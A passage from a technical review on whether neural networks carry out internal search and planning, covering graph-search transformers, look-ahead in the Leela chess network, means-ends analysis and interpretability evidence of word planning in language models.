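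The proof requires a wide network, with a separate direction for every node in the vocabulary. The vector is effectively a checklist with one box per node, so it is more like a list than it first appears. A narrower network could use directions that are only nearly perpendicular, but the nodes would then begin to interfere with each other.

The construction also has no frontier in the strict sense. S, A and B have equal weights in the first thought, even though the network has already expanded S but not A or B. At the next step, the network expands all three, including S again.

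Trained networks do make the distinction, to a degree. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on part of ProsQA, a set of puzzles built from statements such as "every dax is a wug", which form graphs of about 23 nodes. The network was almost always right, while a network of the same size trained to write out its steps solved about 75% of the puzzles, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then took the inner product of each thought with each node's vector, which measures how strongly the thought points towards that node. These are the averages from one of three training runs, all with similar results:

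| Nodes | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet reachable | −0.37 | −0.26 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| Reachable | 3.59 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Frontier | 5.09 | 2.69 | 2.11 | 2.27 |
| Frontier, on the correct path | 6.41 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 9.48 |

The last two rows are subsets of the row above them. Zhu and colleagues define a frontier node at thought $i$ as one exactly $i$ steps from the root. These nodes have clearly more weight than the other reachable nodes, so here "frontier" corresponds to a measurable difference within the vector. The weights also become much more unequal. By the fourth thought, the node on the correct path has more than four times the frontier average, which resembles a best-first search that has nearly settled on one path. This preference doesn't come only from copying the correct path in training, because the weights were much the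 same when each intermediate thought was instead trained to predict a randomly chosen frontier node.

Researchers do not all use "frontier" in this way. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) defines frontier $d$ as the set of all nodes reachable by a path of exactly $d$ edges. Starting from r, with the edges r→a, r→b and a→b, b is in both the first and the second frontier. A breadth-first search with a closed list would expand b once and ignore the second arrival. So a probe that finds "the frontier" may have found the newly reached nodes, the ends of all paths of a given length, or everything reached so far. These sets overlap heavily on small graphs.

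### Why training keeps several paths

It is odd that superposition appears at all when the training data shows only one correct path per puzzle. Zhu, Hao and colleagues examined this in *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), using a simplified second layer and assuming that the first already works. The simplified layer has one important number, $\mu$, which measures how strongly a thought attends to edges that start from nodes it contains. If node $v$ has weight $\lambda_v$ in the current thought, its weight in the next is

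$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u,$$

where the sum runs over the nodes $u$ in the thought that have an edge to $v$. Starting with a weight of 1 on S and taking $\mu = 3$, the first step gives A and B a weight of 3 each. The second gives them 6 each and gives C and D 9 each, so the newest nodes weigh the most, although no rule singles them out. With $\mu = 1$ the order is reversed: A and B end with 2 each, and C and D with 1. Whether the frontier stands out can therefore depend on a single learned number.

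A large $\mu$ helps nodes with many incoming edges the most. If the correct next node has fewer incoming edges than some rival, raising $\mu$ beyond a certain point helps the rival more, so training stops raising $\mu$. Zhu and colleagues proved that $\mu$ then settles at a finite value, which leaves several nodes with comparable weights. $\mu$ grows without limit if the correct node has the most incoming edges. In their experiment, the corresponding difference in attention scores levelled off at around 60 after about 125 passes through the training data. The network also extended the pattern to a third and fourth thought before it had trained on more than two.

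### Do trained language models keep the alternatives alive?

The networks in these two studies were trained only on graph puzzles. Hao and colleagues developed Coconut for language models already trained on large amounts of text, and the evidence of parallel search in those models is much weaker.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) used Coconut to fine-tune four language models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on ProsQA. Removing the continuous thoughts and asking for the answer directly lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and GPT-2 scored 99.0% either way. When the thoughts were translated into words, the final answer dominated from the start, with no progression through intermediate nodes. The models seem to find the answer while reading the question and then carry it through the thoughts unchanged.

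Networks trained from scratch, by contrast, clearly depend on their thoughts. Without them, a two-layer network's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%, and networks of up to 12 layers also lost much of their accuracy. Guessing between two candidates would score about 50%, so removing the thoughts must have disrupted the two-layer network's way of answering as well as any search. Its intermediate thoughts gave more weight to the correct next node than to its wrong neighbours, but the neighbours still got noticeable weight.

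Width mattered more than depth. With the number of weights held at about 15 million, a network with 2 layers and a width of 768 scored 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and a width of 320 scored 72.4%. The deeper network did almost as well without thoughts. This fits the idea that one vector needs enough dimensions to represent several nodes distinctly.

The same researchers suggest that training on text makes models commit to one word at a time. When they gave a pretrained model an equal mixture of several words, its last layers narrowed the prediction to a few possible next words. With random weights, the same model's predictions stayed spread out. The problem also affects Soft Thinking, a method that feeds a model a weighted mixture of possible next words instead of a single word. In a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the mixture with its most likely word left the activations almost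 unchanged (average cosine similarity 0.996). *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites another analysis that reached the same conclusion about Soft Thinking.

A decodable frontier can appear even in a network that has no means of building one step by step. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned GPT-2 using Coconut with a control that went through the same training stages but had fixed, learned tokens in place of the thoughts. The control could not feed one thought into the next, yet it showed the same supposed signature of breadth-first search, with probability moving towards nodes that lead to the answer. Removing the thoughts changed Coconut's accuracy on the graph task only from 98.0% to 97.8%, so the model appears not to use the frontier that a researcher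 can read from it to answer. The method can make a model depend on its thoughts, since the same removal reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.7% to 7.7%.

The original evidence for search in Coconut had a related weakness. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) points out that Hao and colleagues' case study mixed continuous thoughts with written steps, whose probabilities did look like a tree search. But Coconut trains on such mixtures until its final stage, and the case study did not show that the model needs the written steps to solve the puzzles. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) set out to repeat this kind of test by letting a model begin in continuous thoughts and finish in words. But Coconut's reasoning pattern had collapsed, and the method had to be changed before the test could go ahead.

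A pretrained model that reuses its layers provides more promising evidence. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked the probabilities of multiple-choice answers inside Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs a block of four layers repeatedly. The probability first spread over several answers and then gathered on one. In 32% of cases, the model switched from its initial top answer to another. Replacing plausible wrong answers with unrelated ones shortened the period of indecision by 54%. The alternatives stay available for a while, but they are finished answers, not states from which the model generates further states, so the study supports a claim about comparison more than one about a frontier.

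A sharper test would change one alternative at a time. If a thought contains A and B, researchers could subtract B's vector and see whether the network loses the route through B but keeps the one through A. Removing all the thoughts at once, as Rizvi-Martel and Aswal and their colleagues did, shows only whether the thoughts matter as a whole.

### Depth-first search with a written path

A network that writes each node it visits can store part of the search's memory in its output. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved several results about transformers that perform depth-first search this way, and checked the proofs in Lean, a computer proof system. The network reads a list of edges, then writes one node at a time. It moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise returns to the node it came from.

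Ma and Sojoudi's first result is that a single layer is poorly suited to this task. They measure a layer by its representation size, which is the number of attention heads times the width times the bits of precision. This is the amount of information the layer can deliver to one token. On graphs with $N$ nodes and many edges, a single layer needs a representation size of order $N^2$ just to find the child of the current node.

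A single layer has difficulty because an edge's source and target are separate tokens. If the network is at B and the list contains B→D, the token for D holds no information about B until an earlier layer copies it there. Without that earlier layer, the last token would have to collect information about every edge and then work out which edges matter. With two layers, a size of order $N \log N$ is enough, because the first layer can copy each source onto its target. This comparison concerns width, not the number of weights or the running time.

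In the two-layer construction, the second layer has two attention heads. The forward head gives every child of the current node a score of about $c_1$ and subtracts from the score of every node already in the written path. The backtracking head adds up the moves into and out of the current node. A trip to a child and back cancels out, leaving a score of about $c_2$ on the node from which the search first reached the current one. Since $c_1$ is larger than $c_2$, the network backtracks only when no unvisited child remains.

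Suppose the network starts at S in the six-node graph. A and B have equal scores, and it happens to choose A. It continues to C, which has no children, so A now has the highest score and the network returns there. At A, the forward head cancels C, and the network goes back to S. There the forward head cancels A, which leaves B as the best move. The complete output is S, A, C, A, S, B, D, G.

The written nodes serve as a closed list, and they contain the information a program would keep in its stack, the chain of nodes to return to. A program with an explicit frontier would also store B there while exploring A and C, but this network does not write B down. It finds B again in the edge list when it returns to S. This works only because the prompt still contains the edge S→B. Deleting that edge while the network was at C would make it lose the route.

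Additional layers let the network look ahead before each move. For every $k \geq 3$, Ma and Sojoudi constructed a $k$-layer transformer with a look-ahead horizon of

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}.$$

If an unvisited child is within $L-1$ steps of the goal, the network moves to such a child. Otherwise it continues with ordinary depth-first search. Three layers give a horizon of $L=2$, four give 3, five give 5 and six give 9. In the six-node graph, B is two steps from G, so three layers don't help at S and the network may still try A first. With four layers, it can go straight to B. The horizon grows exponentially because reachable sets double, as in path merging. This growth doesn't guarantee short paths or an exponentially faster search, because the test only checks whether a child is close enough to the goal, and the network gets no guidance when the goal is beyond the horizon.

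The result about learning covers only the two-layer network without look-ahead, and little of that network is left to learn. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and much of the second, and trained the weights that determine where the two heads attend. The training data consisted of one small graph with its nodes relabelled in every possible way, and the starting weights had a special symmetric form. They proved that, under these conditions, the loss on every graph with the same number of nodes approaches zero. In a simulation with 16 nodes, the network eventually chose a correct move in all 64,325 search states they tested.

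This is compatible with Saparov and colleagues' failure to train networks on depth-first search in larger graphs, since their networks had to learn every layer from data. No one has proved that ordinary training would produce the whole two-layer mechanism, or the look-ahead in deeper networks. If it did, a researcher would find the visited nodes in the output and sets of reachable nodes in the activations, but would still have to combine them with the edge list to work out which nodes were on the frontier.

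## Does looking ahead in chess amount to tree search?

Unlike the graph puzzles, chess has an opponent who can interfere with a plan. To carry out a tree search in a single pass, a chess network would have to do four things:

1. Represent at least two candidate moves.
2. Represent a continuation of the game for each candidate, including the opponent's reply.
3. Evaluate where each continuation leads.
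4. Choose between the candidates by comparing these evaluations.

Look-ahead requires less than tree search. A network looks ahead if it represents future moves and uses them to choose its current move, even if it follows only one line of play. Any network that assigns probabilities to moves compares scores of some kind, so it meets the fourth requirement for tree search only if those scores depend on where the moves lead.

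### Puzzles with one right answer

The main evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the policy network, without the search. The network assigns a probability to every legal move. It is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million weights and one token for each square of the board. A bot that uses a slightly smaller version, also without search, has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess. Like the network of Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's network learned from the results of searches, because it was trained on games in which an earlier Leela had used tree search.

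In many chess positions, general principles are enough to find a good move without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50% and a much weaker network gave each of them at most 10%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

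This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. Most of the effects Jenner and colleagues found were weaker in the other 17%.

### A future square that affects the present move

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move. The knight never visits h4, so if the activations at h4 affect whether Leela plays the knight move, that is a sign of look-ahead.

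The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made one small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that made Leela stop favoring the winning move but hardly affected the weak network's choice. They then copied activations from the changed board into a run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability Leela gives that move.

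At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. The third move's landing square mattered most in the middle layers, and the first move's in the late layers.

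An attention head in layer 12, L12H12, accounts for part of this shift. The head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which determine how much information moves from one square to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight was the one that moves information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and generally had a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

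Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the third move. Of the network's 360 heads, 78 mostly connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. When a rook made the third move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where it landed. They did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

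Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move. Given the landing square $t_1$ of the first move, the probe scores every square $y$ as a possible landing square for the third:

$$\text{score}(y) = h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1} + c$$

Here $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the activations at the two squares, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned in training. After layer 12, the highest-scoring square was correct in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. The puzzles were limited to ones that Leela solves and in which the best line is nearly forced, so the 92% does not measure how well Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

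These experiments show that Leela represents a continuation for its preferred move, and that this continuation affects how strongly it prefers the move. They also give some evidence of evaluation, because blocking the consequences of the third move does so much damage. The role of the opponent's reply is uncertain, because patching its landing square had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues were unsure why. The replies may have been too obvious, or removing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse.

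The interventions are also less precise than those on the Sokoban network, where researchers could insert an arrow to make the agent follow a new route. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but so do other changes of similar size. The team had no results in which adding a vector made Leela play a different move.

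### One line or two?

Every puzzle in the study has a single best line, so the experiments could not show whether Leela compares that line with alternatives. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Jenner gave this as the reason for writing "look-ahead" instead of "search". Jenner strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares several lines. But it might also examine one promising line and, if it turns out badly, fall back on a safe move chosen by rule of thumb.

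In the interview, Jenner described an unpublished test on a few puzzles where either of two moves could start a checkmate sequence. When the team intervened on one of these moves, Leela still evaluated the position as winning. When they intervened on both, the evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects would suggest. A program that gives a position the value of its best move would behave this way, but so would a simple detector that responds to either of two patterns. The team did not turn this into a systematic experiment, partly because suitable puzzles are hard to find automatically.

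Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, searched about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Leela also had to have one clear prediction for the reply and one for the third move in each line. Only about 600 puzzles met all the conditions.

When Cruz patched the landing square of the first move in one of the two lines, Leela became more likely to play the other line. Patching the landing square of that line's third move often had the same effect. Attention head L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but not noticeably between the lines.

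In these positions, then, Leela seems to represent continuations for two candidates at once. It is harder to say whether it compares them, because probabilities have to add up to 1. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the scores that Leela gives the two moves before it converts scores into probabilities. If all other moves are negligible,

$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = z_A - z_B.$$

Anything that lowers $z_B$ by 1 raises the log odds of A by 1, even if no earlier part of the network has compared the two lines. So we would expect Cruz's result even if the third move of each line affected only the score of its own first move.

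That does not necessarily rule out search. Minimax also scores each first move separately before comparing them, but it compares alternatives at every later move too. Both studies selected positions where the later moves were nearly forced, so even in Cruz's two-line positions, the tree branches only at the first move. However, Cruz found ten puzzles with two mating third moves after the same first two moves. In the puzzle with the strongest effect, both third moves supported the first, but ten puzzles are too few to establish how Leela combines them.

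*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the lines are largely separate in a larger Leela network, BT4. The paper approximates each layer with a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. It lists the 100 features that most influenced each of the two most probable moves. On average, the two lists overlapped by 7.05%. In positions where BT4 clearly preferred one move, switching off a feature changed later features in the same list by 67.1% on average, but later features in the other list by only 1.8%.

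Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The finding fits a network that works out two continuations side by side, but also one with a separate set of pattern detectors for each move. Either way, the network's design makes this separation more likely, because the network calculates a move's score from only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

### How far ahead, and on which boards?

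Cruz also tested longer lines, including 2,200 puzzles with seven moves, four by Leela and three by the opponent. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, while patching the landing square of the seventh usually had a small effect. In the seven-move puzzles that Cruz probed, the probe for the last move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Seven moves therefore seems close to the limit of how far Leela looks ahead. Probes could also predict the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no strong direct effect when Leela's own moves involved different squares.

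The results depended heavily on which squares the pieces landed on. Cruz labels a puzzle 112 if the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. L12H12 mattered most in these puzzles. In puzzles labelled 122 or 123, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 was also more important when the line ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, was more important in longer lines without checkmate.

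Head L12H12 responds to the same pattern later in a line. If the fourth move captures on the square where the third move landed, the head tends to carry information back from the fifth move. A search program similarly reuses its operators at every depth, but those operators apply wherever a move is legal, while this mechanism depends on a particular pattern of captures.

L12H12 also often carries information from the fifth move directly to the first, whereas minimax would pass a value back one move at a time. Passing a value back that way would also require heads in other layers, because L12H12's layer runs only once per forward pass.

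Cruz could not settle whether Leela's behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A commenter on Jenner's post had already described how pattern matching might produce it. A network could learn that moving a knight to g6 is often strong when the enemy king is on h8, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check. This network would also need information about h4, so patching h4 would harm its play.

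Jenner replied that there is a continuum between such patterns and a general search algorithm, and placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads are involved in many different kinds of position.

The commenter proposed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Researchers would train a network to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but leave one type of checkmate out of the prediction training data. A network that follows its own chosen moves to the end of the line could still recognize the checkmate there, while one that relies on patterns would never have learned that this pattern leads to mate. Jenner expected the result to depend on how broad the missing type was and how much computation the two tasks shared, so the experiment might not distinguish the explanations.

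One position that Lin and colleagues studied is hard to reconcile with a reliable search. White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A program that looked one move ahead and tested for checkmate would always find this. BT4 slightly preferred a pawn capture on g7:

| Probability (%) | Original position | White's g2 pawn removed | Feature for the g2 pawn switched off |
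|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8 | 91.7 | 90.6 |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The g2 pawn has no part in the checkmate. Lin and colleagues traced its influence to features related to defence, which made BT4 favour a more cautious move. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles. But in this position, at least, checkmate was one consideration that others could outweigh, rather than a test that settled the choice of move.

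### Correct moves that Leela abandons

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They used the logit lens, a method that feeds the activations from an intermediate layer into the network's output stage. This shows which move Leela would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. The moves generally improve in later layers. In a tournament between layers, the rating rose from 1117 at layer 11 to 2268 for the complete network.

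In some puzzles, however, an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the full network did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using filters like those of the 2024 study. In 45.6% of them the best line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The logit lens also revealed immediate checkmates that Leela chose in an intermediate layer but not in its final output.

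The researchers repeated the three main tests from 2024 to check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions. Patching the landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, although smaller than in solved puzzles. Cutting the key weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. The probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Look-ahead was therefore still working, and something else overrode its result. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still Leela's first choice after the last attention component, so only the final MLP could have changed that choice.

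The replacement move is usually safer. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. To track this preference through the network, the researchers scored positions for properties such as king safety, using formulas from an old version of Stockfish, and calculated how each layer's favoured moves would change those scores. Early and middle layers favoured attack, while late layers put more weight on safety.

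To test whether this shift causes the failures, Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations near the end of the network so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

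This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. But with steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than uncover solutions it had already found. Because puzzle solutions are so often sacrifices, steering a network toward riskier moves should help somewhat whether or not it has looked ahead.

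Tree search requires comparing the positions that different moves lead to. Leela has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the position after the correct move and the position after the move Leela chose. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the estimate was higher for the position after the correct move. A program that tried both moves and compared these estimates would nearly always have chosen correctly, but Leela's single pass did not.

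When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them, so the training target does not explain the failures. They suggest that caution suits most positions in the training games, and that Leela also applies it in rare positions where caution is a mistake.

A conventional chess program plays whatever move its search returns. In Leela, look-ahead only contributes to activations that other components also change. Researchers can therefore show that a search-like mechanism has a causal effect and still be wrong about which move the network will play. To show that look-ahead decides a move, they have to remove it and see whether the choice changes. Sandmann and colleagues tried this on forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the key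 weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move in only 29.9% of cases, so in the rest other information was enough to keep it first. A wrong move doesn't show that look-ahead is absent either, since Leela may have found the right move and dropped it.

Removing the override without harming Leela's play is difficult. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, found that BT4 ranks the correct move second in 71% of the puzzles it fails. They trained it further through self-play without search and penalized it for abandoning moves it had originally rated as promising. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength held steady or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved more on tactics but lost about 260 rating points in play. One likely reason is that the kind of sacrifice that solves a puzzle seldom works in ordinary positions.

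## Does means-ends analysis describe how language models plan words ahead?

Tree search chooses a step by exploring where several steps lead. Means-ends analysis instead compares the current situation with the goal and picks a step that removes a difference between them. This seems a plausible method for a language model, which can end a line of verse on a rhyme even though it writes one token at a time and can't go back to change a word. Some models represent a word before they write it and choose earlier words to suit it. The goal therefore shapes the steps that lead to it, as in means-ends analysis, but no study has yet shown that models compare the text so far with the goal and choose words to remove a difference between them.

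### How the General Problem Solver worked

Newell and Simon developed the General Problem Solver, or GPS, with J. C. Shaw to study problem solving in general and to model how people do it. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a later version in detail. The core of that program handles objects, operators and differences only in the abstract. Everything specific to a subject is in a separate package, with one for symbolic logic and one for the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle. Each package includes a table of connections, which lists the operators that might reduce each kind of difference.

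GPS has three types of goal, and each can create goals of the other types:

- To transform object A into object B, GPS matches the two. If it finds a difference, it sets a goal to reduce that difference, and then a goal to transform the result into B.
- To reduce a difference, GPS looks it up in the table of connections, picks an operator that it hasn't tried and that seems feasible, and sets a goal to apply it.
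- To apply an operator, GPS matches the object against the operator's conditions. If they fit, it produces a new object. If they don't, it sets a goal to reduce the difference between the object and the conditions.

In Newell's short example, GPS has to turn $R \wedge (\neg P \rightarrow Q)$ into $(Q \vee P) \wedge R$. The symbols $\wedge$, $\vee$, $\neg$ and $\rightarrow$ mean "and", "or", "not" and "implies".

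| Current expression | Difference from the target | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R \wedge (\neg P \rightarrow Q)$ | $R$ is on the left instead of the right | $A \wedge B \Rightarrow B \wedge A$ | $(\neg P \rightarrow Q) \wedge R$ |
| $(\neg P \rightarrow Q) \wedge R$ | The left part has $\rightarrow$ instead of $\vee$ | $A \rightarrow B \Rightarrow \neg A \vee B$ | $(P \vee Q) \wedge R$ |
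| $(P \vee Q) \wedge R$ | $P$ and $Q$ are in the wrong order | $A \vee B \Rightarrow B \vee A$ | $(Q \vee P) \wedge R$ |

The matching routine compares whole expressions before their parts, so GPS works on the position of $R$ first. For a difference in position, the table of connections lists an operator that swaps two sides. GPS rejects the version for $\vee$ because the expression's main symbol is $\wedge$, and accepts the version for $\wedge$. In the second step, the operator turns $\neg P$ into $\neg\neg P$, which simplifies to $P$. GPS also checks that it is making progress, and continues because it ranks a wrong symbol inside one part as a smaller difference than a wrong order in the whole. A final match finds no differences. The run takes ten goals, four to transform, three to reduce and three to apply.

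In this problem, GPS can apply every operator as soon as it selects it. *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) gives an example where an operator can't be applied immediately. Three men have to cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. Large weighs 200 pounds, Medium 120 and Small 80. VanLehn modelled a nine-year-old girl's solution as means-ends analysis. She first sends Medium and Small across. Large is still on the wrong side, and the obvious operator is to sail him over, but that requires the boat to be on his side, so getting it back becomes a subgoal. Small sails back, and Large crosses. Medium then sails back for Small, and the two cross together.

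Small's return trip makes the situation look worse, since he had already crossed and is now back where he started. Hill climbing that counted the men on the far bank would rule out this move, but means-ends analysis allows it because it serves a subgoal.

The method therefore needs four things while it runs:

1. A goal that the program can compare with the current object.
2. A difference, computed from that comparison.
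3. Operators indexed by the differences they reduce.
4. Subgoals for making a chosen operator applicable, after which the program returns to its earlier goal.

As VanLehn notes, if the operators' conditions are always met, means-ends analysis just applies one operator after another from the starting point. Subgoals let it plan backwards from an operator it cannot use yet.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

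Much of the interest in planning by language models comes from a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. This is evidence against improvisation, in which a model writes a plausible line and looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are similar to those in the study of the chess network BT4.

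When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either Haiku doesn't always plan or their method misses some of its plans.

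Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object in *What's the plan?* that this evidence rests on a few examples from a closed model, which outsiders cannot check. Later researchers used models with public weights, and they also had to decide what would count as planning.

### Two definitions of planning a word

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define a model as planning if at least one of its features passes two tests. Each feature adds a vector to the residual stream. A feature passes the first test, future-token encoding, if the logit lens, applied to this vector, ranks a later word of the text among the top tokens. In the second test, precursor influence, the researchers steer against the feature at an earlier token by subtracting a multiple of its vector, then let the model write on from there. The feature passes if the next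 token changes, at least one word between that token and the later word changes, and the later word disappears. A model improvises if the feature for a word affects the text only just before the model writes that word.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also set two conditions. Forward planning requires a representation of a word or concept that causes the model to produce it at least two tokens later. Backward planning requires the same representation to cause the model to write a context that "licenses" the word, or makes it fit. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" and already represents Austin at the word "Texas". If erasing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model has planned forward. It probably hasn't planned backward, because it would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

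The backward condition is stricter than precursor influence. Removing a feature may send the text in a different direction, so that the words in between change and the later word never appears. Nainani and colleagues exclude cases where the text breaks down into nonsense, but a fluent change of direction would pass their test even if the original words had done nothing to prepare for the later one.

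Hanna and Ameisen also show that a model may not use what a probe can decode, which is why they ask for interventions. They had models continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. In two Qwen-3 models and one from the Llama-3 family, probes on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. They then replaced all the activations at that token with activations from a prompt that led to a different animal. The model switched to the new animal in fewer than 10% of cases. There was little to plan, since most of the sentences would have suited many animals, as in "a small, curious fox".

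### Planning and improvising in the same program

Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on the carrot couplet. It rhymed successfully with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no group of features passed both tests. Gemma improvised the rhyme, whereas Haiku plans ahead on the same task. At the last word, features for sounds combined with features for compulsion, probably prompted by "had to grab", to select "habit".

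The researchers then studied 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve and found both planning and improvisation, sometimes in consecutive tokens of one program. In one task, the model had to write Python code that sorts a list of pairs by the second element of each pair. That means writing a comma after the name of the list and then a sorting rule that contains the index 1. A feature that promotes "1" was active before the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program sorted by the wrong element.

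In another task, the model computes tetrahedral numbers with the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Suppressing a feature for "2" makes the model switch to an incorrect recursive formula. The earliest planning feature the researchers traced is in the first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. That is surprisingly early for a plan about one factor of a formula, because the model has combined little information from the prompt by then. The feature may do something more general that the model's use of the formula depends on.

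In a third, more convincing case, the model must write code that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number. Just before the model starts its code, a feature in layer 17 of 26 promotes "sort". The model writes "digits" and then sorts the list. With the feature suppressed, it begins with a variable for the maximum instead, never sorts, and fails the tests.

If the later word also occurs in the prompt, a feature for that word may only reflect that the model has read it, so Nainani and colleagues label such cases "can't say". They also compared the instruction-tuned model, which has had extra training to follow requests, with its base model. Among the tasks the tuned model could solve, the base model handled the improvised ones correctly but did worse on those that involved planning. They infer that the extra training improves an existing ability.

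### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the shortest plan that would meet their conditions. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it needs some information about the noun before writing it. The test set has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 require "an". The researchers put one completed example before each description to show the format.

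They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All of them usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time. The larger models did better when "an" was correct, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose it in more than 80% of those cases.

To see how the models chose, the researchers used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate the model's MLPs using features. For MLP input $h$, a transcoder computes

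$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

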